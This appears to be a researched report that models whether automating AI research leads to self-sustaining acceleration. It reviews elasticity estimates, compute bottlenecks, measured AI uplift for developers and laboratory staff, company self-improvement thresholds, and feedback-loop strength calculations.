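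Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disputes Jones's forecasts. Jones's fastest scenario has growth reaching 13% a year by 2040, while Bayesian Investor expects earlier automation to raise it to at least 30%. This view is compatible with the weak-link model, which does not specify how quickly the links disappear. Chan and colleagues similarly think that an intelligence explosion could still happen despite tasks that are difficult to automate, as long as AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

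Jones and Tonetti's work casts some doubt on Tadepalli's value of 0.61. Studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that these are upper limits for σ, because firms in the data could also automate new tasks, which made replacement look easier than it would be with a fixed set of tasks. GATE's value draws on estimates of the same kind, so it may be too high. If σ were 0.3, the ceiling for a laboratory with half of its tasks automated would be 2.7 instead of 5.9. However, AI research is much less varied than an economy that includes nursing and house-building, so its tasks may replace one another more easily.

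### Do experiments hold everything back?

Tadepalli's model includes the compute that runs AI researchers but leaves out the compute that runs their experiments. If ideas have to wait for experiments, all the ceilings above are too high. More thought can make some experiments unnecessary, since a careful researcher designs better tests and drops weak ideas early. Sceptics answer that no amount of thinking can replace eventually trying an idea at scale.

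Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far researchers and experimental compute can replace each other. This elasticity is different from the one between tasks but works the same way. A value above one means one input can largely replace the other, and a value near zero means a laboratory needs both in fixed proportions.

Whitfill and Wu infer the elasticity from what laboratories buy. Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute can easily replace researchers' work, laboratories should have responded by buying far more of it for each researcher. Using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024, they estimate an elasticity of 2.58. This means that compute per researcher rose by about 2.6% for each 1% rise in pay relative to the price of compute,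 which makes the two easy substitutes. Compute took a growing share of the laboratories' spending as it became cheaper, the opposite of what Jones and Tonetti found for computers in the wider economy.

Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. Perhaps what a laboratory needs is a certain number of experiments close to the size of its largest models, however much compute each one takes. Suppose chips become ten times cheaper while the largest models grow a hundredfold. An experiment near full size now costs ten times as much. If laboratories keep paying for such experiments as the price climbs, they presumably can't do without them. On this version the elasticity is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. (The theory does not allow negative values.)

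Suppose researchers and compute start with equal weight, and AI multiplies the labour by ten while the stock of chips stays the same. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 2.58, the laboratory's effective research effort rises to about 4.6 times its original level. If the elasticity is zero, research effort doesn't rise at all, even if AI can do every task that people do.

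Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute that year went to training other than final runs implies a very different ratio. Using the wrong ratio would not distort the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but it could distort both if the true ratio had changed.

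The second result is more open to doubt. The fixed ratio assumes that a laboratory could run the same number of full-size experiments every year. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, so the equation's nearly perfect fit to the data is weak evidence. The first result depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the elasticity crossed one, the dividing line between substitutes and complements.

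The two versions differ mainly on how much small experiments reveal. If a trial at a thousandth of full scale predicts full-scale results, a laboratory can run a thousand trials with the compute needed for one full-scale trial. Whitfill and Wu show that their estimate would not change if the ability to extrapolate this way stayed constant. But if AI became better than people at extrapolating, the same chips would support more useful experiments, and the bottleneck would ease as automation advanced. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed.

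Other inputs could run short too. Cunningham and colleagues list high-quality data, inference compute and training compute alongside experiments and human labour. As any of these fell behind, more capable AI would have less effect on research.

### How late the gains come

The task model shows how much of the gain in output comes near the end of automation, assuming that experiments don't hold research back. If a laboratory has AI labour equal to a thousand times its staff, complete automation raises its output about a thousandfold, or roughly ten doublings. The next table groups these doublings by the share of the work AI had taken over when they occurred.

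| Elasticity σ | Doublings from the first 50% of tasks | From the next 40% | From the last 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 6.6 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| 0.61 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.83 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 0.9 |

With an elasticity of zero, two thirds of the doublings in output come from the last tenth of the tasks. Someone who watched the laboratory automate half of its work would have seen output double once and might reasonably have concluded that AI was only a useful tool. With an elasticity of 0.83, each tenth of the tasks, including the last, adds about one doubling.

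Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano could therefore be about this number. Yudkowsky expected people to set the pace until close to the end, which fits the upper rows. Christiano expected people to be adding only modestly to research by the time they left it, which fits the bottom row. Both views could be consistent with the same gradual rise in the automated share, because the effect of automation can have a threshold even if automation itself does not. Evidence that AI is taking over tasks one at a time therefore does not show which of them is right.

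The timing also depends on how the automated share approaches 100%. If it rises by the same number of points each year, gains that depend on the last tasks arrive suddenly. Aghion and colleagues instead examine a case where AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. A fixed number of researchers then work on fewer and fewer tasks, so the research effort on each task grows at a constant rate.

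Tadepalli's estimate from time horizons follows this second path. Three doublings of the horizon would raise the automated share from 50% to 80%, then 92%, then 97%. The share rises less with each doubling, but the ceiling on output is multiplied by the same factor each time, about 2.5 with σ at zero and about ten with σ at 0.61. If AI labour grew fast enough to keep up, research effort would grow by about the same factor between 92% and 97% as between 50% and 80%. An index of the automated share could therefore level off just as the effects of automation became very large.

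Existing data cannot yet show which row of the table is closest to the truth. If all the work that Claude led at Anthropic in August counted as fully automated, the automated share would be 26%, and output could rise to at most 1.35 times its previous level with σ at zero, 2.2 times at 0.61 and 5.9 times at 0.83. People still supervise that work, so the real limits are lower. But a laboratory that knew its automated share and how much faster its research had become could rule out any elasticity whose ceiling was below that speed-up. For example, if fully automating a quarter of the tasks had made research three times faster, σ would have to be above 0.61.

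## How much faster AI makes AI research

To work out how far cheap AI labour makes up for scarce human judgement, a laboratory needs to know how much faster its research has become. Researchers call this speed-up "uplift", meaning how many times more a person or team gets done with AI than without it. Published figures range from a slight slowdown to a thirteenfold gain. They differ mainly because some measure single tasks, while others measure a person's whole output or a company's code. Hardly any measure progress in AI itself.

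### Timing single tasks

The narrowest studies time people on one task at a time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites controlled experiments in which developers finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI.

In early 2025, METR tested whether such gains carried over to real projects. According to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

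The trial's finding that AI slowed developers down is out of date. The trial used tools that are now several generations old, and its few developers knew their code unusually well, which probably left AI little to add. But the developers misjudged how AI affected their speed, which is a reason to doubt the self-reported speedups in every survey since.

METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). These are speed-ups of about 1.2 and 1.04 times, but neither is statistically distinguishable from no effect.

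METR considers the results unreliable because the people and tasks that gain most from AI were missing. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

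Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of the gain from AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take five hours by hand, and AI saves 4% of the time on seven of them and 90% on the other three. AI makes her 1.4 times as fast across all ten tasks. If she leaves those three out of the trial, she is measured as only 1.04 times as fast.

Agents also made the timing unreliable, since developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. METR is therefore changing the design. It could run shorter, better-paid trials, give everyone the same tasks, or assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. The last option would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but even more of those who rely on AI would refuse to join.

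In another study, METR (2026) estimated speed-ups without a control group. It collected 5,305 transcripts of seven of its technical staff using Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time the staff spent. The speed-ups range from about 1.5 to 13 times. They apply only to work that staff chose to give to Claude Code, and their accuracy depends on the model's estimates for tasks that nobody did without AI.

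### Asking people what they gain

Surveys can cover a person's whole job. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics, how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. The median answer was 3 times as long. METR also asked how much AI increased the value of their work, for example by asking how many months they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without it. The median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

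*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) explains such differences by separating three kinds of uplift. Suppose a researcher used to spend 30 hours a week planning and analysing experiments and 10 hours writing code. AI makes her coding five times faster, so her old week's work now takes 32 hours instead of 40, an uplift of 1.25 on old tasks. She uses the eight spare hours to have AI build dashboards that would have taken her 40 hours by hand. Without AI, this new week's work would have taken 80 hours instead of 40, so her uplift on new tasks is 2.

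Her uplift in value is at least 1.25, because she could have spent the spare hours on more of her usual work. It is at most 2, because she would have built the dashboards before if they had been worth 40 hours of her time. Asking her how long her current work would take by hand gives 2, the highest of the three numbers.

Cunningham and Whitfill call work "Cadillac tasks" when uplift on new tasks is far above uplift in value. A possible example is the more than 800 fixes Claude made at Anthropic in April 2026, which cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were clearly useful, but the company would hardly have assigned someone to them for that long.

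METR's respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected it to do so by 2.5 in March 2027. This suggests a steady rise, although the first figure relies on memory and the last is a forecast. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. Two had public work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

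The best-known figure from inside a laboratory is much higher. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees across its research teams, and the median respondent reported getting about four times as much done with Claude Mythos Preview as with no AI, according to the model's system card.

Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. Cunningham and colleagues call fourfold "very likely to be an overestimate". METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys count the time they would need to do all their present tasks without AI, which measures uplift on new tasks. The poll asked about projects that people would have worked on even without AI, which should reduce the problem but can't remove it, because AI also adds optional tasks within a project.

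METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and that they ask managers or people who study productivity, who may judge the gains less generously than the workers do.

### Counting code and pull requests

Output counts do not depend on anyone's opinion. The best-known is the eightfold rise in the code each Anthropic engineer merges. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, notes that output rose quickly, from 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter and then to eight times.

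Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, ten developers had some tasks with AI allowed and some without, and Kwa calculates that they wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. He doubts this explains much of the recent rise at Anthropic, because AI already wrote most of the code there when output was 2.5 times the old level.

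He and colleagues made a more careful count at a mid-sized software company outside the AI laboratories. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told his engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, which he chose to measure by pull requests (packages of code changes that a developer submits for review). The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

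Some of that rise might have happened without AI. To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to that of coworkers in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use, because they treat the steep rise of early 2026 as a general change over time rather than an effect of AI.

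The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. However, AI use was not randomly assigned, so the most eager developers may have changed other habits when they adopted it. The company makes ordinary business software, and its engineers had unlimited access to AI tools, so He and colleagues regard the results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

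The gain built up gradually. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept rising as they used it more. In one version of the analysis, it reached twice its old level after nine months. He et al. also looked for jumps after the release of three new Claude models. They found increases, but they found an equally large one after a fake release date chosen as a check, so the data can't show whether any single model made a difference. The gain was 44% in repositories created since 2022 but only 12%, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in older ones.

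Growth in pull requests can overstate growth in finished software. In September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

### From a faster task to faster progress

When AI speeds up a single research task, the gain shrinks in several steps before it reaches overall AI progress. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours of staff time, with 50 for writing code, 10 for reviewing it and 40 for choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Suppose AI then makes writing that code five times faster.

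| What the laboratory measures | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Writing code | 5 |
| The whole project, if review takes as long as before | 1.67 |
| The whole project, if review takes twice as long | 1.43 |
| Value produced, if a fifth of staff time goes on extras worth half as much | 1.29 |
| Progress in AI methods, with no extra compute for experiments | 1.15 |

The largest loss comes from work that AI has not sped up. METR (2026) made a similar calculation for a wider range of jobs, using a fivefold time saving on the tasks that people bring to Claude. Those tasks make up about 11% of the work, so total output rises by only about 17%. Even 17% is probably too high, because within each type of task people tend to bring Claude the cases where it saves the most time.

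The weight given to the faster tasks can also distort the estimate. Cunningham (2025) shows that when the faster tasks can easily replace other work, a simple estimate understates the gain if it uses working hours from before AI and overstates it if it uses hours from after. When the faster tasks are poor substitutes for other work, the errors are reversed. If coding now fills most of a researcher's day, multiplying its current share of hours by its speed-up could therefore overstate AI's benefit.

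Some of the speedup is next lost in review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, leaving twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The company responded partly with more human review but mostly with AI review. The share of pull requests that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so quality did not collapse, but this measure misses defects that nobody has found yet.

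A laboratory that followed this example could avoid the loss in the table's third row. But it would take a larger risk than a business software company, because an unnoticed bug in an experiment can make a bad idea look good and misdirect research for months.

People spend some of the time AI saves them on work they would not have done without it. Kwa has seen colleagues at METR build a tool to visualise the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redo a project's whole statistical method for a single check. Such work would add to the gain if people chose it purely for its value, but Kwa suspects they sometimes choose it because coding with AI is fun.

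Experiments cause the last loss in the table. AI can write the code for a thousand experiments, but it does not supply the chips to run them. Kwa uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

research speed-up = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

If the labour speed-up is 1.29 and compute stays the same, research goes 1.15 times as fast. The formula assumes that researchers and compute can replace each other moderately well, with an elasticity of substitution of one. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of this elasticity are 2.58 and roughly zero, so the exponents are a guess in the middle of a wide range.

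The table's estimates are low because they assume that every project needs the same amount of code. Kwa instead assumes that researchers use more code when it becomes easier to produce, for example by running more analyses. He starts from Anthropic's eightfold output and assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. If code and other work can replace each other moderately well, a researcher's uplift is the square root of eight, or 2.83.

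This result hardly changes with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0.5, researchers shift time to other work when coding gets faster, so to write eight times as much code they must write it 23 times as fast. They then spend 17% of their time coding, and the hours they free raise their total output by a factor of 2.75. If σ is 2, they spend 83% of their time coding, at 4.8 times the old speed, and their total output rises by a factor of 2.91. If σ were zero, the strictest kind of bottleneck, they would need code and other work in fixed proportions and code output could at most double, so an eightfold rise seems to rule that case out.

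That argument works only if the new code is as useful as the old. Kwa estimates an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. If AI also writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, the range falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. His central estimate is about 2.5, though he says others at METR disagree.

An eightfold increase in code gives the researcher a 2.5-fold gain. Putting 2.5 into Greenblatt's formula, with compute held constant, gives a 1.7-fold research speed-up. That is still a large effect for partial automation, and it could be larger, because Kwa leaves out any help AI gives with planning, reading or interpreting results.

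### Speed-ups that developers treat as thresholds

AI companies have named certain speed-ups as warning signs. Anthropic checks whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the overall pace of its AI progress. In the April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, which Kwa quotes, the company said it was "well short" of this and that the gains were mostly in engineering, with less in research judgement. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, did not report a doubling either.

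This statement is hard to reconcile with the fourfold uplift reported in the same Mythos Preview system card. Under Greenblatt's formula, research doubles in speed when researchers become 3.5 times as productive, so a true fourfold uplift would already have more than doubled the speed of research. Either the staff overestimated their gains or experiments slow research more than the formula assumes. Outsiders can't tell which, because Anthropic has not published how it measures the overall speed-up.

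METR's outside assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI's speedup may be close to the twofold threshold. METR estimated that the pace of benchmark gains had doubled. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level, but the estimate is uncertain enough that the true figure could be above or below two.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on which abilities require stronger safeguards, sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers, relative to how they worked in 2024, as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it can do the work of a superhuman research scientist, or if it brings about a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for several months in a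 row. The High level has no numerical threshold, so OpenAI has to judge whether a model has reached it. The fivefold speed-up at the Critical level is far beyond any current estimate. Under Greenblatt's formula, researchers would have to become about 19 times as productive to achieve it with compute held constant.

The companies set these thresholds on a continuous scale, choosing round numbers at which they think the risks call for a response, much as a government chooses a speed limit. Research doesn't change in any particular way when its speed-up goes from 1.9 to 2.1. Whether the feedback is self-sustaining depends on how much each further improvement in AI adds to research, so a doubling doesn't show that it is.

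A company can therefore cross such a line without noticing. Suppose the true speed-up grows by 5% a month and the company's estimate is always a fifth too low. The estimate reaches two almost five months after the true figure does. If the company then waits six months to confirm that the doubling is sustained, its research will be running at more than three times the old pace by the time it announces the doubling. An estimate that is too high would cause a false alarm, and self-reports have so far tended to be too high.

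Better AI also makes the speed-up harder to measure. The doubling is relative to how fast the same laboratory would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe. METR's follow-up trial had difficulty because developers would no longer work without AI, and a laboratory where AI leads much of the research would find it even harder to form a comparison group. Trials with such a group are the most reliable way to measure the speed-up, but they may no longer be possible by the time it nears a threshold.

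A limit on the speed-up caused by AI also leaves out growth in compute. Kwa considers a laboratory that gets eight times as much compute over two years while its researchers become 3.5 times as productive. By Greenblatt's formula, its research would be about five times as fast, although AI's contribution would only just have reached a doubling. Estimating how much time is left to prepare for more capable models requires the total speed-up.

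Regular estimates with error ranges would give more warning than a statement that a model is above or below the threshold. If an estimate may be 20% below the true value, a measured speed-up of 1.6 times could be a true speed-up of 2 times. A company that wants its safeguards ready by the time research speed doubles would therefore have to start on them before its estimate reached 1.6.

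## When partial feedback becomes self-sustaining

A laboratory can double the speed of its research with AI and still need more staff and chips every year to keep its progress from slowing. Whether it needs them depends on how much extra research it gets from each further improvement in AI, and how much that research improves AI in turn. The loop strength, G, combines these two effects. Without additional staff or chips, the laboratory's progress would slow down if G were below one and keep speeding up if G were above one.

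Cunningham and colleagues calculate G by multiplying three quantities, each of which requires different data:

G = returns to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency

### Estimating the three quantities

Returns to research are the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When progress is steady, they equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues start from a 2024 estimate that efficiency triples every year. The staff of frontier laboratories and the stock of AI chips have also roughly tripled every year, so returns to research are about 1.

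The response of capability to efficiency is the best measured of the three. It is about 6.5, which means a model's ECI score rises by about 4.5 points when its training compute doubles. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, since a laboratory can use the compute it saves for more training.

They found almost no evidence on how research effort responds to capability, because studies of uplift rarely relate it to how capable the model is. Instead, they calculated how large the response would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. If a laboratory doubles its research effort, efficiency doubles and its models gain 4.5 ECI points. The loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points then more than double effective research effort again, which requires a gain of about 15% per point. Switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 was a gain of one point,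 so Anthropic would have been past the threshold if the switch had made its research more than 15% more productive.

The real response seems weaker. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not yet shown that AI made engineers faster. If AI has since made researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, the gain is about 9% per point, which gives a G of about 0.56. For G to average one over those 16 points, productivity would have had to rise almost twelvefold.

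### How firm the calibration is

The 9% is probably too high as an average, because the staff probably overestimated their uplift and experiments limit how much research speeds up when researchers work faster. If the true uplift were 2.5, the gain would be 6% per point and G would be at most 0.37.

However, an average doesn't show whether the response has risen recently. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be 17% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is increasing. Their estimate also combines different models, since the 16 points are for Opus 4.8 and the fourfold uplift is for Claude Mythos Preview.

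The 15% threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on how quickly algorithmic efficiency has grown, and published estimates of that growth differ widely. The next table recalculates the threshold for five of these estimates, assuming that research effort tripled every year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research | Threshold per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× (pretraining, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
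| 2.5× (pretraining, frontier models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3× (pretraining) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5× (all stages of development) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10× (all stages of development) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% per point would already be enough for AI progress to sustain itself, and G would be about 1.2. The conclusion that it does not yet do so therefore depends on a growth rate that researchers have not settled.

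Cunningham and colleagues also describe how to estimate the missing quantity from a laboratory's accounts. If a laboratory divides its budget sensibly, the share it spends on running AI researchers indicates how much its research effort depends on AI labour. Older estimates imply that one extra ECI point is equivalent to 15% to 30% more AI labour. To reach the 15% threshold, a laboratory would then have to spend between half and all of its R&D budget on inference. Even a response of 9% would require between 29% and 58%. Cunningham and colleagues think the share is still small, which would put G further below one than the survey suggests.

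An experiment that measures what extra capability adds to research would give a better estimate. A company could randomly assign its researchers to the newest model or an older one and compare what they achieve. Unlike in METR's trials, nobody would have to work without AI. But neighbouring models may be only a point apart, so the company would need many researchers, or a wider gap between models, to tell a 9% gain from a 15% one.

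Freezing compute might also change the quantities themselves. Some of the measured growth in efficiency comes from methods that work well only in very large training runs. If training compute stopped growing, a laboratory might discover good methods it could not use, and G would be lower than past data suggest. Cunningham and colleagues counter that researchers may have found methods for large runs because they expected their runs to keep growing, and that under a fixed limit, researchers or AI systems doing their work might look for methods suited to smaller runs.

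### What a loop below one does

When G is below one, the rounds of feedback together multiply the original gain by 1/(1−G). On a steady path, with staff and compute growing at constant rates, the same factor multiplies the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. Feedback makes efficiency grow 1.25 times as fast if G is 0.2, twice as fast if G is 0.5 and five times as fast if G is 0.8.

Weak feedback can therefore have large effects. But it only multiplies growth that comes from adding staff and compute, so progress still slows if a laboratory stops adding them.

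The multiplier also takes time to build up. Suppose staff and compute together triple every year, and efficiency also triples every year until G rises from zero to 0.5. In the simplest version of the equations, the laboratory gains half of the extra speed after one year and about 80% after two. At a G of 0.9, the multiplier is ten, but the laboratory would need two years to get halfway to that speed, and by then G would probably have changed again. While G is rising, the laboratory never reaches the speed the multiplier gives, so its progress does not jump at G = 1, where the formula goes to infinity.

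### Crossing one while staff and compute still grow

The growth equation in Cunningham and colleagues' paper shows what happens near one. The numbers here are not theirs but come from putting round figures into that equation. Returns to research are 1, and a fixed amount of research effort adds the same amount of efficiency every year, however much there is already (economists would say that the elasticity of new improvements to existing efficiency is zero). The equation then becomes

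yearly change in the growth rate = growth of staff and compute − (1 − G) × growth of efficiency

The change on the left is proportional, so 0.1 means the growth rate rises by about a tenth in a year. Suppose efficiency and the combination of staff and compute both start out growing at a continuous rate of 1.1 a year, which means each triples every year.

| Loop strength G | Change in the growth rate if staff and compute keep growing | Change if they stop growing |
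|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.99 a year | −0.11 a year |
| 1.0 | +1.10 a year | 0 |
| 1.1 | +1.21 a year | +0.11 a year |

As long as staff and compute keep growing, progress speeds up in all three rows. After a month, the growth rate would rise from 1.10 to 1.19 with a G of 0.9 and to 1.22 with a G of 1.1. Nobody could detect that difference with current measures of capability. If G rose from 0.9 to 1.1 over a year or two, the capability curve would steepen gradually, with no kink when G passed 1.

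Growth speeds up with a G above 1 and slows down with a G below 1 only if staff and compute stop growing, and even then the difference takes years to become large. The growth rate would take four and a half years to double with a G of 1.1, and about nine years to halve with a G of 0.9. In practice, G would not stay constant for that long, because AI would get better at research and the remaining ideas would get harder to find.

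### Rapid progress without runaway feedback

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar result with a model that includes a delay between an improvement in AI and its effect on later research. He uses a "reproduction number", a term from epidemiology, where it means the average number of people that one infected person goes on to infect. In AI research, it compares how much an improvement helps later research with how much harder the next improvement has become:

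reproduction number = potential gain in research productivity × share of that gain that reaches the next system / increase in difficulty

For example, an improvement might be able to make research 10% more productive, but slow reviews and a shortage of experiments might let only 60% of that gain through. Research then becomes 6% more productive. If the next improvement is 5% harder to find, the reproduction number is 1.2. If stricter reviews let only 40% of the gain through, the number would be 0.8. The same AI system could therefore be above the threshold at one company and below it at another, and a company could cross the threshold by reorganising its work without building a better model.

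When capability is measured by the logarithm of efficiency, the reproduction number equals G. Burtsev shows that G can pass one before anyone sees progress accelerate, because the strength of amplification rises smoothly from zero there. Progress can also be rapid when G is well below one, if a laboratory hires many people or buys many chips. He concludes that the slope of a benchmark chart cannot show whether a laboratory has crossed the threshold.

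The delay limits how fast feedback can work, because an improvement has to get into a working model before it can help produce another, however quickly a laboratory does research. With six months between models and a reproduction number of 1.1, the extra capability from one improvement would take at least three and a half years to double. With a reproduction number of 2, it could double every six months.

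Burtsev also simulated progress towards a fixed limit on what one general approach to AI can achieve. He placed human-level AI halfway to the limit and superhuman AI at 80%, and set the baseline so that reaching the halfway mark takes 24 years without feedback. He then varied only the strength of the feedback. The peak reproduction numbers in the next table follow from his formulas.

| Peak reproduction number | Years to the halfway mark | Further years to the 80% mark |
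|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 24 | 72 |
| 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Even when the reproduction number never exceeds 0.18, feedback brings the 80% mark forward by more than 20 years. In the 1.06 case, the number rises above one only briefly and falls back before the halfway mark because ideas get harder to find, but the laboratory keeps its lead. Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback and the difficulty of research without data to estimate them, so the dates are not forecasts. The table is useful mainly for showing that stronger feedback has larger effects, whether the reproduction number is below or above one.

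### Fast automation instead of complete automation

Tadepalli shows that feedback could sustain itself even if people always kept some research tasks. In his model, a laboratory has a fixed number of researchers and fixed inference compute. Better AI helps in two ways, and the task model showed that a laboratory needs both. AI becomes more efficient, so the same compute supplies more labour on tasks it can already do, and more capable, so fewer tasks are left to people.

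Partial feedback sustains itself only if AI efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. Each doubling of cumulative research must more than double the AI labour that the laboratory's compute supplies. It must also more than double the limit that the tasks still done by humans place on research output. If either condition fails, progress eventually slows or settles at a constant rate. Neither condition requires AI to do any particular share of the work.

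Tadepalli estimates both from growth rates. The computation needed to perform a task at a fixed standard has been falling about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold. Dividing the first continuous growth rate, 0.92, by the second, 0.86, gives efficiency returns of 1.07, so each doubling of research makes AI labour about 2.1 times as plentiful, only slightly more than the doubling required.

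The capability estimate uses METR's time horizons. Tadepalli attributes 46% of their growth to better software and counts only that part, because growth from extra compute would stop if compute were frozen. Tadepalli then converts the software part into a shrinking share of tasks done by humans, which gives capability returns of 3.45. Each doubling of research cuts the human share to about two fifths of its previous size and raises the ceiling on research output about elevenfold.

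Both central estimates are above one, but their ranges (0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability) extend well below it. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values and checked whether each met the conditions.

| Result | Share of simulated draws |
|---|---|
| Efficiency and capability both improve fast enough | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
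| Neither improves fast enough | 7% |

He stresses that the 49% is not a probability of self-sustaining acceleration. It depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published estimates, and those estimates describe past AI development using noisy data from different periods.

How fast efficiency grows matters most. Tadepalli combines four estimates of this rate, which would give efficiency returns from 0.1 to 1.4 if each were used alone. The lowest estimate includes only methods that help at every scale of training. Both conditions were met in 85% of the simulated draws in the fastest fifth for efficiency growth and in none of those in the slowest fifth. A shortage of compute for experiments, which his model leaves out, could stop the acceleration even if both conditions held.

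These results can be true even if G is now well below one. Tadepalli's conditions describe where the feedback would end up if recent rates of improvement continued, while Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong it has been since early 2025. For example, in Tadepalli's model, if a laboratory has too little compute for AI to do every task it could, G is 1.07 multiplied by AI's share of all research labour, with AI labour measured by the number of people needed to do the same work. If AI supplies a third of the labour, G is 0.36. G reaches one when AI supplies about 93% of the labour, or 14 times as much as the human staff.

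### Loops that strengthen one another

These calculations treat a laboratory's software research as a single loop. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026), in the working paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, developed a more general theory in which progress in one field of research also helps others. Their theory also includes wider economic loops, such as AI raising output and the economy investing part of that output in more computing power.

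The network can sustain itself even when none of its parts could do so alone. Suppose a 1% gain in AI software leads to a further 0.6% gain in software and a 0.5% gain in chip design, while a 1% gain in chip design leads to a further 0.6% gain in chip design and a 0.5% gain in software. Each has a loop strength of only 0.6 on its own, but if both improve by 1%, the next round improves each by 1.1%. For the general case, Cunningham and colleagues list all such effects in a matrix and calculate its dominant eigenvalue, which is 1.1 in this example. Growth accelerates if this eigenvalue is above one.

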